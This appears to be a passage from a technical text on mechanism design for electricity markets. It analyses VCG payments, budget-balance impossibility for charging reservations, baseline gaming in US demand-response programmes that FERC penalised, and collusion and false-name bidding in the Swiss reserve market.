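Suppose each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. The average gain from trade is then 2, counting the occasions when no trade occurs. Myerson and Satterthwaite also show how to calculate the smallest outside subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. Delacrétaz and colleagues point out that this subsidy equals the expected gain from trade when both traders' values have the same range, so it is 2 here. *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges* (2001) notes that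 exchanges with several buyers and sellers face the same impossibility if participation is voluntary, even when honesty need not be a dominant strategy.

### The impossibility result for reservations

The theorem of Su and colleagues applies if two drivers might compete for a session where their values can lie anywhere in a common range, efficiency gives the session to whichever of them values it more, and the choice between them does not affect anyone else's session. No mechanism can then be truthful on the day, efficient, reservation-aware and budget-balanced at the same time.

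The proof reduces the station to Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem. Suppose the reservations are free. Drivers who keep their reserved sessions cannot owe anything on the day either, so any money has to come from the two competing drivers. One holds the session and the other may want it, so they are a seller and a buyer with no outside funds.

A mechanism can have any three of the four properties. In the example with values of 7 and 10:

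- VCG with reservations as property gives up budget balance.
- Making driver 2 pay driver 1 its reported value of 7 gives up truthfulness, because driver 1 could claim that the slot is worth 8.
- Banning exchanges gives up efficiency.
- An ordinary VCG auction that ignores the reservations gives up reservation awareness.

The theorem depends on the step in which reservations are free. Su and colleagues assume that the day-ahead payment can be anything from zero to the holder's value. Zero is realistic for a quiet slot, since the Clarke payment is zero when only one driver wants it. But a station that always charged for reservations could use the money to cover later deficits. If both drivers' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, an average fee of 2 would cover the average deficit. Covering the deficit in every case would require a fee close to 12, and hardly anyone would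 reserve at that price. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against deficits on every day, but a station could still break even over a year.

The conflict is worse if the no-subsidy condition replaces budget balance, because reservation awareness, efficiency and no subsidy are incompatible even if the operator knows everyone's values. Driver 1 paid 2 for a slot now worth 7, so keeping the slot is a gain of 5. To give it up willingly, the driver must end the day with at least 5 more in cash than at the start, which is a subsidy.

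Su and colleagues then try a weaker form of efficiency. The operator maximises total value but may not move a driver to a session worth less than the driver's guaranteed profit, which is the value of the reserved session minus the price paid for it. This removes the need for a subsidy but gives drivers a reason to lie. Suppose there is one port and three slots, and driver 1 has reserved slot 1 at a price of 2.

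| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, case A | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Driver 1, case B | 7 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Driver 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Driver 1 is guaranteed a profit of 5. In case A, slot 3 is worth less than 5 to driver 1, so the best permitted schedule moves driver 1 to slot 2 and gives slot 1 to driver 2. In case B, slot 3 is worth enough to meet the guarantee, so driver 1 moves there and driver 3 gets slot 2. Driver 1 therefore loses slot 2 when its value for that slot rises. Let D be the extra price of slot 2 over slot 3. Honesty is optimal in case A only if D is at most 2.5, and in case B only if D is at least 3.5.

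### Posted prices on the day

As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose a VCG auction the day before, followed by posted prices on the day. The operator approaches drivers one at a time, for example as they arrive. Each driver can keep the reserved session at no extra charge, or cancel it for a full refund and either leave or buy any free session at its posted price. Prices may depend on what earlier drivers chose, but not on the current driver's choice.

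| Rule on the day | Truthful on the day | Efficient | Reservation-aware | Individually rational | Budget-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VCG | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| VCG with reservations as property | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Posted prices | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Honesty is optimal with posted prices because each driver picks the best available option. The refund makes the rule individually rational, meaning that no driver is worse off for taking part, and no driver receives a net payment. Many stations already use prices that change with demand, so the rule would be familiar to drivers.

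The loss of efficiency can be large. Suppose driver 1 has reserved slot 1 and driver 2 has reserved slot 2, each for a fee of 1. On the day, each driver values the other's slot at 7 and their own at 2, so swapping would raise the total value from 4 to 14. But the operator approaches the drivers one at a time. The first finds the other slot taken and keeps their own, and then the second does the same. VCG would make the swap and pay each driver 5. The operator would then pay out 10 after collecting only 2 in reservation fees, a deficit of 8.

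The simplest version of the remedy charges a driver the same price for every session, equal to what that driver paid the day before. A driver with a reservation can therefore switch to any free session at no extra cost. Su and colleagues prove that the final schedule then satisfies

total value ≥ best possible value − ε − δ.

Here ε is how far the reserved schedule falls short of the best one, judged by the drivers' actual values. The other term, δ, is the total value of the reserved sessions that turn out to be worth less than their holders paid. The proof considers each driver's choice in turn:

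- Keeping the reservation leaves the total value unchanged.
- Switching to another session at the same price makes sense only if that session is worth at least as much to the driver, so the total cannot fall.
- Cancelling and leaving makes sense only if the reserved session is worth no more than the driver paid, so any loss of value is part of δ.

The result is therefore nearly efficient if drivers' values change little overnight and the day-ahead auction assigned the sessions well. Posted prices are guaranteed to do little harm to a good reserved schedule, but they may not fix a bad one. In the example with values of 7 and 10, driver 1 keeps the slot and the station loses the full gain of 3 that an exchange would have created.

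The order of arrival can matter too. Suppose driver 1's value falls to 1, so it cancels. Driver 2 can buy the slot only if it arrives after the cancellation. The operator could also set a different price for each session, based on how much assigning that session would have harmed the other drivers according to the day-ahead bids. Either way, the prices come from outside the same-day reports, which is one of the two ways Vickrey saw to make his scheme cheaper. Su and colleagues have not yet used real charging data to test how much their worst-case results matter in practice.

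### Honesty the day before

None of these results shows that drivers bid honestly for reservations. Su and colleagues argue that honesty is hard even to define at that stage. If a session will be worth somewhere between 10 and 20, any bid in that range could be honest, depending on the driver's attitude to risk.

Trading reservations again on the day can also distort day-ahead bids when drivers know their values in advance. Suppose one slot is worth 7 to driver 1 and 4 to driver 2, and VCG will treat reservations as property on the day. If driver 2 holds the reservation, it will receive 7 for giving up the slot, and otherwise it gets nothing. Driver 1 ends up with 7 if it holds the reservation, and with 7 − 4 = 3 if it has to buy the slot on the day. The reservation is therefore worth 7 to driver 2 but only 4 to driver 1, so driver 2 would be willing to bid more in a day-ahead auction even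 though it values the slot less.

Posted prices remove this resale profit, but full refunds encourage a different misreport. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of needing a slot worth 10 and otherwise has no use for it, so the slot is worth 1 to them on average. A rival bids 6. If the driver bids 10, they get the reservation for 6 and can cancel for free nine times out of ten. Their average gain is 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.40, while bidding 1 would gain them nothing. By the time the driver cancels, the rival may have gone elsewhere.

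A cancellation fee would discourage such bids, and the mechanism could remain reservation-aware, because drivers could still keep their sessions at no extra charge. But drivers whose plans changed would lose money, so the mechanism would no longer be individually rational. Designing the mechanism for cars with uncertain departure times involved a similar choice, because false reports had to be penalised without penalising bad luck.

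### Deficits in curtailment and imbalance markets

The deficit can be much smaller relative to the gains when more parties trade. Mahuze, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection*, study data centres and other large users that must reduce their consumption when the grid is short of power. Users who would lose a lot from an interruption can pay others to cut back in their place. Each user trades from an initial obligation to cut back, which plays the same role as a reservation.

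VCG makes honest reporting a dominant strategy in this market but needs a subsidy in all three test networks. In one network with 24 nodes and eight participants, the participants' payoffs add up to $13,827,573, while the power they receive is worth about $13.58 million to them. The subsidy has to cover the difference of roughly $250,000 for each shortage, which is about 4% of the value that trading adds compared with the original obligations. In a simplified model of the New York grid, where a transmission bottleneck limits trade with Long Island, the deficit is about $10.2 million, or 12% of the added value. When only two drivers exchange a slot, the deficit equals all of the value added by the exchange.

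A single price for all trades would balance the budget, but Mahuze and colleagues found that it would also reward false reports. In their smallest network, one participant could raise its payoff 197% by reporting nearly five times its true interruption cost. The amount it had to cut did not change, so it gained only by raising the price. In the 24-node network, the largest gain was 284%.

Eriksen and Kazempour (2026), in *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, consider how a Danish electricity supplier could divide the cost of its customers' forecast errors. Pooling 19 customers let some errors cancel out, which cut the total cost in 2024 by 10%, to €179,981. Under their version of VCG, no customer pays anything, and some receive money for turning the pool's imbalance from a harmful direction to a harmless one. The supplier would have paid customers €10,995 and also borne the whole cost of the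 errors, leaving a shortfall of €190,976.

Most of this shortfall comes from how Eriksen and Kazempour define the payment, which covers each customer's effect on the other customers but not on the supplier's own bill. The charging station's payment rule included the station among "the others", so drivers paid for the energy it bought for them. If the Danish supplier did the same, each customer would pay what it adds to the total cost. Eriksen and Kazempour calculate the payments under this rule separately, and the shortfall is only €10,995, or about 6% of the cost. Neither version has to induce honest reporting, because the supplier makes all the forecasts itself.

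### Redistribution and repeated trade

An operator can reduce the conflict by using a rule that produces a surplus and refunding part of it. A refund that depends only on other drivers' reports gives the driver who receives it no reason to misreport. Suppose driver 1 holds a slot, and drivers 2 and 3 value it at 10 and 9. The operator runs an ordinary VCG auction that ignores the reservation, but pays driver 1 the lower of the other two reports, 9, whether or not driver 1 keeps the slot.

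If driver 1 values the slot at 7, driver 2 wins and pays 9, driver 1 receives 9, and the budget balances exactly. But if driver 1 values it at 11, driver 1 keeps the slot, pays 10 and gets 9 back, a net payment of 1 for a slot it had already reserved. This rule is truthful and efficient and never runs a deficit in the example, but the holder can lose up to the gap between the two rivals' values, which tends to be small when many drivers want the slot.

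Athey and Segal's mechanism balances the budget by making honesty optimal only on average over the others' types, though participants who owe money may want to leave. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that this weaker form of honesty is not enough to balance the budget of a single efficient exchange with voluntary participation. Repeated exchanges make this easier, because the prospect of future profit can replace some of the money that the platform would otherwise have to pay traders now.

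*Dynamic Double Auctions* (Balseiro, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a seller who repeatedly offers items to the same buyers. At first, the winning buyer pays its full reported value and the seller receives only its reported cost, so the platform keeps the whole gain from trade. Traders still do best by reporting honestly, because a report that loses them money now earns them a larger profit later. Once the buyers' payments pass a threshold, the platform starts to pay out those profits by charging the winning buyer only the second-highest value and paying the seller the highest.

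The platform may still have to subsidise individual trades in this later phase, but over the whole series its budget balances on average and with high probability. Trade is efficient in all but a vanishing share of periods, and no honest trader loses money in any period. The proof assumes that values are independent from one period to the next and that everyone knows their distribution. It also assumes a permanent seller, whereas at a charging station a driver may have a slot to give up one day and need one the next.

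The impossibility also depends on the assumption that each euro matters equally to a trader. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. They find that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough even when the parties have substantial private information. Their result seems more relevant to a large industrial contract than to a charging session worth a few euros, which hardly changes a driver's wealth.

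## Demand response and reports that contain only quantities

The charging station's records of every reservation showed exactly what a driver would give up in an exchange. In demand response, a grid operator pays customers to use less electricity than they otherwise would. Nobody can measure the amount they would have used, called the baseline, so the operator has to estimate it from past consumption or ask the customer.

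Suppose a programme pays 10 per unit of reduction, and a customer would use 5 units in any case. If the customer claims a baseline of 8 and uses 5, it receives 10 × (8 − 5) = 30 without reducing its use.

With a baseline b and consumption q, the payment is 10b − 10q. If the customer cannot influence b, the 10b term does not affect how much electricity it is best for the customer to use, just as a Groves payment can include any amount that does not depend on the bidder's own report. This condition fails when the customer sets its own baseline. A VCG auction that treats customers as ordinary buyers needs no baseline, because they pay for what they use.

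### Inflated baselines in US programmes

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, has penalised several companies over inflated baselines. In the three cases below, two from New England and one from Indiana, the programmes paid the market price for the gap between a baseline and the metered load. None of the programmes used VCG payments, so the cases show what baselines can encourage but not how VCG performs.

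Two paper mills in Maine joined a day-ahead programme run by New England's grid operator. The operator set a new participant's baseline by averaging its purchases from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. It then kept updating the baseline, but left out any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to reduce its load. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per MWh, which was nearly always below the market price. A mill that offered $50 every day could therefore keep its original baseline almost indefinitely.

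Rumford Paper normally generated almost all the electricity it needed. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill turned its generator down during the measured hours in July 2007 and bought power from the grid instead, at a cost of about $120,000. Its purchases rose to between 30 and 45 MW just before 7 a.m. and fell to between 5 and 10 MW just after 6 p.m. The mill then resumed its usual operations and offered reductions every working day until February 2008. The grid operator paid $3,336,965 for these reductions, of which Rumford received $2,836,419.

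Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return its share and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the company was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3,036,419 for both, including $200,000 for the penalty.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue used the same method on a smaller scale. It turned its generator down by 3 MW during the measured hours, which cost it about $10,000. The grid operator paid Lincoln $5,015 for the first day of claimed reductions and $445,901 in total. Lincoln denied that it had deliberately created a misleading baseline, but in 2013 FERC found that it had broken the rule against market manipulation. FERC ordered it to pay a $5 million penalty and return $379,016.

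Lincoln did not pay, so FERC went to court, and Lincoln filed for bankruptcy while the case was pending. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gave FERC a claim for both sums against a company that was unlikely to be able to pay in full. The grid operator had already changed the programme in February 2008, when it raised the minimum offer to $121 per MWh so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often.

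Enerwise Global Technologies enrolled customers in an emergency programme run by PJM, the grid operator for an area that includes Baltimore. One method PJM allowed compared a customer's load during an emergency with a baseline taken from the surrounding hours of the same day. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) on Enerwise says that the Maryland Stadium Authority switched on stadium lights and other equipment before a test in 2009 and three emergencies in 2010. The authority's staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could.

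Witnesses saw the lights on at a baseball park on a day without a home game, and PJM refused to use the baseline from that day for the 2010 emergencies. The extra load earned no additional money in either year. Enerwise had to return $20,726 related to a backup generator that could not run reliably alongside another one. It also paid a $780,000 penalty and agreed to spend $500,000 on better metering and controls, without admitting or denying a violation.

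A case at an Indiana plant where Linde separates air into industrial gases involved much larger sums. The regional grid operator calculated the plant's baseline from days in the previous 45 when the operator had not accepted an offer from Linde. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. From 2020 it ran some equipment solely to increase its electricity use, and released the resulting gases into the air. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the local utility agreed to return $7.7 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation.

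At the paper mills and the Linde plant, consumption on a few days affected payments on many later days because the programmes' rules linked them.

### Why quantities are not enough

Even if every customer reported its baseline honestly, the platform would not know whose consumption to reduce. Suppose a laundry and a bakery each want 1 unit in each of two evening slots. The grid can supply 2 units in the first slot but only 1 in the second. Going without power in the second slot would cost the bakery 12 but the laundry only 3, because the laundry can finish its washing in the morning.

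The bakery and the laundry both report the same list of quantities, (1, 1). They would report the same lists if the bakery's cost were 3 and the laundry's 12. A rule that uses only quantities must choose the same schedule in both cases, so it chooses the wrong one in at least one of them. Choosing by coin toss would cost 7.50 on average, while the efficient schedule costs 3.

No payment rule can solve this problem if both businesses report their quantities honestly, because the platform receives the same information in either case. A payment might lead the laundry to ask for less than it wants, but the mechanism would then rely on a misreport. Under VCG, the laundry would report a cost of 3 and the bakery a cost of 12, so the laundry would go without and the bakery would pay 3.

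### A mechanism for self-reported baselines

*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) begins with a mechanism in which customers report only their baselines. Each customer values every unit up to its true baseline equally, gets no value from any more, and pays a retail price e for each unit it uses.

After receiving the reports, the platform calls each customer with probability α. A customer that is called receives r for each unit by which its consumption falls below its reported baseline. A customer that is not called pays a penalty of at least e for each such unit.

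Exaggerating the baseline by one unit earns the customer r if the platform calls it. If not, the customer can pay the penalty or use a unit of electricity it does not need, much as Linde did, so the exaggeration costs it e. Exaggerating therefore does not pay on average if

αr ≤ (1 − α)e, or equivalently α ≤ e/(r + e).

Understating the baseline only reduces the reward. Honest reporting is therefore optimal whatever the other customers report, provided r is also high enough that even the most reluctant customer cuts back fully when called.

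With a retail price of $0.15 per kWh and a reward of $1.15, the platform can call each customer in at most 11.5% of events. Linde, by contrast, could collect payments on 38 days for every 7 on which it bought extra power. This is an α of 84%, above the limit of 50% that applies if the reward equals the price of power. Linde could also choose the days itself.

Customers do not report what their electricity is worth to them under this mechanism, so it has to pay them all enough to satisfy the most reluctant one. In an example from Muthirayan and colleagues, customers' values range from $0.30 to $1.30 per kWh, and each kWh of reduction costs $1.51 on average, including the cost of recruiting customers. The theoretical minimum for mechanisms of this type is about $0.71 per kWh.

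Their main mechanism therefore also asks each customer for its value per kWh, which lowers the average cost to $0.84. It works as follows:

1. The platform ranks customers by reported value and divides them into groups. Each group has enough low-value customers to deliver the whole reduction, and others in reserve.
2. It selects a group at random and calls the low-value customers in that group.
3. It pays each of them, per kWh, the highest value among the customers it would have called from the group without that customer, minus the retail price.
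4. Customers in reserve pay the retail price for each kWh by which they fall short of their reported baselines.

Suppose the platform needs 10 kWh and a group has four customers with 5 kWh each, valued at $0.30, $0.50, $0.80 and $1.00 per kWh. The platform calls the first two. If either were absent, it would call the third instead, so each receives 0.80 − 0.15 = $0.65 per kWh, which is also the Clarke payment in this example. A large customer can receive more than its Clarke payment, because the price for all its units depends on the most expensive customer needed to replace it.

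Muthirayan and colleagues prove that reporting both numbers honestly is a dominant strategy if customers do not know how the platform divides them into groups. This restriction is substantial because the general VCG proof holds even for bidders who know every detail of the rules.

A customer that knows how the platform forms groups can gain by lying. The first customer in the example loses electricity worth $0.30 per kWh but saves $0.15 on its bill, so it earns 5 × (0.65 − 0.15) = $2.50 when called. The platform calls it with probability 0.15/0.80, so its average profit is $0.47 per event. Suppose the next group consists of the customers with values of $0.80 and $1.00, with two more in reserve at $1.20 and $1.30. If the first customer reports a value of $0.90, it replaces the $0.80 customer in this group. Its reward rises to 1.20 − 0.15 = $1.05 per kWh, and it earns $4.50 when called. The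 probability that the platform calls it falls to 0.15/1.20, but its average profit rises to $0.56 per event.

The mechanism also assumes that customers know their baselines exactly. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow consumption to vary unpredictably and return to reports that contain only a baseline. A customer that is not called now pays x²/(2λ) for a gap of x between its report and its consumption, in either direction. If p is the probability of being called, the average exaggeration is

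(d + λ) × pr/(1 − p),

where d measures how strongly the customer's consumption responds to price.

Exaggeration remains profitable because a quadratic penalty is very small for small gaps. The customer raises its report until the marginal penalty reaches pr/(1 − p), where a further increase would cost as much as it earns. The gap is then λpr/(1 − p). To reduce the penalty, the customer also uses an extra dpr/(1 − p) of electricity, which accounts for the other part of the formula.

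With a 10% probability p of calling each customer and a reward of $0.05 per kWh, the paper's numerical examples imply that customers exaggerate by roughly 2% to 3% of their normal consumption. Calling customers less often would reduce the exaggeration, but the platform would have to recruit more of them. At 10%, it already needs ten groups that can each deliver the full reduction. Honest customers may also lose money by taking part, because their consumption fluctuates and they pay penalties when it differs from their reports. The platform can prevent these losses by not penalising small differences, but customers may then exaggerate more.

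In *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets*, Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2022) instead ask customers for the probabilities of different baselines and costs. They combine VCG with penalties based on many days of reports, as in the mechanism for cars with uncertain departure times.

### One number per bidder

A mechanism can reach an efficient schedule from very short reports if it relies on a Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Suppose two factories share 10 units of power. When a factory has x units, its marginal value for power is 12 − x per unit if it is factory 1 and 6 − x if it is factory 2. The efficient schedule gives them 8 and 2 units respectively, because both marginal values are then 4. The total value is 74.

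In the Kelly mechanism, which engineers developed for communication networks, each bidder pays a sum it chooses and receives a proportional share of the resource. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) cites a theorem by Johari and Tsitsiklis that every Nash equilibrium of this mechanism achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible total value. In the example, the factories receive 6⅔ and 3⅓ units in equilibrium, for a total value of 72.2. Factory 1 bids low because a higher bid would raise the price of every unit it buys, so it gets too little.

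VCG-Kelly mechanisms remove this loss by combining one-number bids with VCG payments. The platform chooses a simple formula, such as θ ln x, to stand in for the bidders' value functions, and each bidder reports only its θ. The platform then finds the schedule with the highest total stand-in value and calculates Clarke payments from the same values.

With this formula, the platform divides the power so that θ/x is the same for both factories. Bids of 32 and 8 produce the efficient schedule, because 32/8 = 8/2 = 4, and they are also an equilibrium. When a factory gets more power, its payment rises by the stand-in value that the other factory loses, so it raises its bid until its true marginal value equals the other's stand-in marginal value. When both factories do this, their true marginal values are equal.

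But 32 is factory 1's best bid only if factory 2 bids 8. If factory 2 bids 15, factory 1 does best by bidding 35, which gets it 7 units. Factory 1 therefore has no dominant strategy. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016) notes that mechanisms of this kind cannot in general make honest reporting a dominant strategy, but gives conditions under which an efficient equilibrium exists and every equilibrium is efficient.

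The stand-in formula also raises both factories' payments. In equilibrium, factory 1 pays 12.88 and factory 2 pays 7.14. If they reported their complete value functions under VCG, they would pay 8 and 6.

One number is enough here because each factory cares about a single quantity. It is also enough for a driver who cares only about the total charge by morning. A battery owner whose costs depend on the quantity in each of 48 slots has 48 marginal costs to match, so one number is not enough. The argument also requires marginal values that fall smoothly, which rules out costs such as that of starting up a generator. Chremos and Malikopoulos describe a related VCG mechanism by Yang and Hajek in which each bidder reports two numbers, a price per unit and a maximum quantity.

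### Exchanging prices and quantities

The platform can also ask bidders in steps how much they would want at different prices. At a price of 2, the factories would want 10 and 4 units, which is more than the grid can supply. At a price of 5, they would want 7 and 1, which leaves some power unused. At a price of 4, they would want 8 and 2, which is the efficient schedule. Each answer is only a quantity, but it reveals a marginal value because it refers to a price, unlike the lists from the laundry and the bakery.

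The platform must ask more questions to calculate the VCG payments. To find what factory 1 owes, it asks factory 2 how many units it would want at prices from 4 down to 0. Without factory 1, factory 2 would use 6 units instead of 2, and the answers show that the extra units are worth 8 to factory 2. Factory 1 therefore pays 8.

The Consensus Planning Protocol automates such exchanges for plans with many quantities. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, combine it with VCG payments for a retailer and its suppliers. A plan, x, states how many units of a product arrive at each warehouse in each week. In every round, a coordinator sends each party's software a list of prices, π, and a proposed plan, z. The software replies with the plan that maximises

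u(x) − π·x − ‖x − z‖²,

where u(x) is the party's value for the plan and the last term penalises distance from the proposal. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which would reward distance and is presumably a misprint.) The coordinator then adjusts the prices and the proposal and asks again. If marginal values never rise as quantities increase, or more precisely if the value functions are concave, the plans converge to the efficient one. The coordinator repeats the process without each party to calculate the payments.

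The software can keep a party's costs and capacities private, because the coordinator sees only the answers. Bergemann and colleagues state that submitting software that answers truthfully is a dominant strategy. This holds only if every program answers as if it were maximising one fixed value function, whether or not that function is the party's true one. Each program is then equivalent to a complete report, so the general proof applies.

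As in the dynamic pivot mechanism, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy if the parties can adapt their answers to what has happened so far. Suppose A values a delivery slot at 10. B will bid up to 9 if it infers from the early prices that A wants the slot, and only up to 2 otherwise. If A answers honestly throughout, it pays 9 and gains 1. If it first pretends not to want the slot and asks for it only later, it pays 2 and gains 8. Honest answers are still a best reply to rivals whose answers are consistent with a fixed value function. This guarantee also requires the coordinator to continue until it finds the exact optimum.

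With only one supplier, the retailer can replace the questions with a price list. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the retailer would normally order 40 units for warehouse 1 and 60 for warehouse 2. For any other plan, it charges the supplier for the retailer's extra transport cost, plus a fixed fee of $50.

| Units at warehouses 1 and 2 | Retailer's extra cost | Charge to supplier | Supplier's own cost | Supplier's total |
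|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | $0 | $0 | $610 | $610 |
| 30 and 70 | $10 | $60 | $560 | $620 |
| 20 and 80 | $20 | $70 | $510 | $580 |
| 10 and 90 | $30 | $80 | $460 | $540 |
| 0 and 100 | $40 | $90 | $470 | $560 |

The supplier chooses 10 and 90, which is also the efficient plan. This plan saves the two companies $120 in total, of which the supplier keeps $70 and the retailer $50. The supplier cannot influence the charges, so choosing its favourite plan is a dominant strategy, and it never has to describe its costs.

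Without the fee, VCG would charge the supplier $30 and pay the retailer $150. The $120 deficit equals the total gain from coordination, as it did when two drivers exchanged a charging slot. Because the retailer also runs the mechanism here, it covers the deficit and breaks even, while the supplier keeps the entire gain.

The retailer can therefore profit by overstating its extra costs, since the mechanism guarantees honesty only from the supplier. The fixed fee has the same effect as adding $50 to the extra cost of every alternative plan. The fee does not change which alternative the supplier prefers, but if it exceeded $120, the supplier would keep the usual order, eliminating the gain. The retailer cannot know this limit in advance because it depends on the supplier's private costs.

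The charges also depend on a baseline, which is what the retailer would have ordered without coordination. When the companies replan every week, Bergemann and colleagues assume that the supplier would have delivered the usual order in full. Without this assumption, the payment could go in either direction, and they say that finding a baseline that resists manipulation is then an open problem.

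## The Swiss reserve market, collusion and false identities

The general proof assumes that each bidder acts alone and under one name. Collusion and false names are a practical concern when the same few companies bid in repeated auctions, as power producers do when they sell reserves to a grid operator. *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour, 2016) examines the effects VCG payments would have in the Swiss reserve market.

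### How Switzerland buys reserves

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so grid operators pay plants to stand ready to correct any difference. Primary reserves respond within seconds. Secondary reserves correct the remaining difference over the next minutes, and tertiary reserves replace them, typically after a quarter of an hour. In Switzerland, a plant that sells 20 MW of secondary reserve must be able to raise or lower its output by 20 MW, while positive and negative tertiary reserves are separate products.

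Sessa and colleagues describe the Swiss market under the rules of 2014 to 2016. The operator, Swissgrid, holds a weekly auction and then daily ones. A bid states a quantity and a price per MW for being available, and Swissgrid must accept all of the quantity or none. A plant may submit several bids of which Swissgrid can accept only one, so the plant can quote separate prices for 20 MW and 40 MW. Swissgrid pays winners what they bid, and pays them more if it uses the reserve.

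Swissgrid does not know the daily bids when it settles the weekly auction. It therefore models several possible sets of daily bids, based on past ones, and minimises the cost of the weekly bids plus the expected cost of the daily ones. The probability that reserves fall short must be less than 0.2%. This requirement links the two stages, because Swissgrid can buy less in the weekly auction if it expects to buy more in the daily ones.

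Paying winners their own bids gives every plant a reason to bid above its cost. Sessa and colleagues propose a VCG version that selects bids in the same way but pays each winner its bid plus the amount by which its presence lowers the expected total cost. The general proof covers this version, but a plant's honest weekly bid must include the profit it gives up by not selling the same capacity in the daily auctions.

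### Four bids of zero

Suppose an operator needs 800 MW. One large plant offers exactly 800 MW for 40,000 francs and another offers the same for 50,000, so the first wins and receives 50,000. Now four small plants enter, each offering 200 MW for nothing, and all four win. If any one of them were absent, the other three could not cover the demand, and the operator would have to buy the 800 MW block for 40,000. Each small plant therefore saves the operator 40,000, and VCG pays it that amount. The operator spends 160,000 francs in total, although one large plant offered the whole quantity for 40,000.

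The four plants may really have no costs. But if each has a cost of 15,000, their honest bids would add up to 60,000 and lose. By agreeing to bid zero, each would make a profit of 25,000, and the true cost of the reserves would rise from 40,000 to 60,000.

The agreement needs no enforcement, because no plant gains by bidding honestly when the other three bid zero. The fourth plant receives 40,000 whether it bids 0 or 15,000. Its false bid benefits only the other three, which would each receive 15,000 less if it bid honestly. The plants must still coordinate. A single zero bid among three honest ones loses the auction, and if only two plants bid zero, each of those two receives 10,000, which is 5,000 less than its cost.

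The operator would see the same four bids if they all came from one company with a cost of 60,000 for the full 800 MW. The company would lose the auction if it bid under its own name, but by bidding under four names it receives 160,000 and makes a profit of 100,000.

### The core and payoff monotonicity

An outcome is in the core if no group that includes the operator could do better by dealing among themselves. The outcome with four zero bids is not in the core, because the operator and the first large plant could agree on any price between 40,000 and 160,000 and both be better off.

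Let C be the lowest total cost when every seller takes part, C(−i) the lowest cost without seller i, and C(−G) the lowest cost without any member of a group G. An honest seller's VCG profit is C(−i) − C. Sessa and colleagues show that the VCG outcome is in the core exactly when every group G of winners satisfies

Σ [C(−i) − C] ≤ C(−G) − C,

where the sum runs over the members of G. The members' separate profits may not exceed what the group saves the platform as a whole. For the four zero bids, the left side is 160,000 and the right side is 40,000.

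A related condition, payoff monotonicity, requires that a seller's VCG profit never rise when more sellers join. The small plants' profits violate it, because one plant alone would be useless to the operator and earn nothing, but it earns 40,000 when the other three join.

Payoff monotonicity guarantees a core outcome, and the reason is easiest to see with two winners, i and j. Monotonicity means that i earns no more with j present than without:

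C(−i) − C ≤ C(−i, j) − C(−j).

Adding j's own profit, C(−j) − C, to both sides gives

[C(−i) − C] + [C(−j) − C] ≤ C(−i, j) − C,

which is the core condition for the pair. Larger groups follow by removing one member at a time. Sessa and colleagues also prove the converse: if VCG outcomes are in the core for every possible set of participants, then every seller's payoff is monotone.

### Why rising marginal costs help

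The operator in the example is vulnerable because the large plants sell only one big block. Suppose they instead offer 200, 400, 600 or 800 MW, and each further 200 MW costs more than the last. If the first plant's steps cost 7,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000 francs, it still charges 40,000 for everything. But the operator can now replace any one of the small plants for 7,000, so each zero bid earns 7,000. Plants with costs of 15,000 would lose 8,000 each. (Sessa and colleagues use slightly different steps, the last of which is cheaper than the one before and so does not quite meet their own condition.)

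Their theorem covers a single auction for a fixed quantity of one product. If every seller bids in equal steps and each step costs more than the previous one, payoffs are monotone. The proof first shows that when a new seller joins, the platform buys no more than before from any existing seller. The existing sellers then have cheaper steps left to sell, so replacing any one of them costs less.

Both manipulations then fail:

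- Whatever the other members of a losing ring bid, no member can do better than report honestly. By monotonicity, its profit from an honest report is no higher than if the rest of the ring had stayed away. That profit is zero, because the platform had no use for any of them at their true costs.
- The core condition limits the combined profit of several false names to what they save the platform together. A single bidder would earn the same amount with the same combined offer.

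Splitting the large block into steps is not enough if the steps become cheaper. In another of Sessa and colleagues' examples, the first plant charges 12,000, 25,000, 33,000 and 40,000 for the four quantities, and the second charges 12,000 for each of its first three steps. A single zero bid for 200 MW then earns 40,000 − 33,000 = 7,000. The same bid earns 12,000 if there are three more zero bids.

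### Several kinds of reserve and a second stage

The Swiss market buys several reserve products in quantities that can vary. Karaca gives a similar example in which an operator needs 100 MW each of positive and negative tertiary reserve, but 100 MW of secondary reserve could replace both.

| Product | Offers for 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Secondary | $500 |
| Positive tertiary | $350 and $400 |
| Negative tertiary | $250 and $400 |

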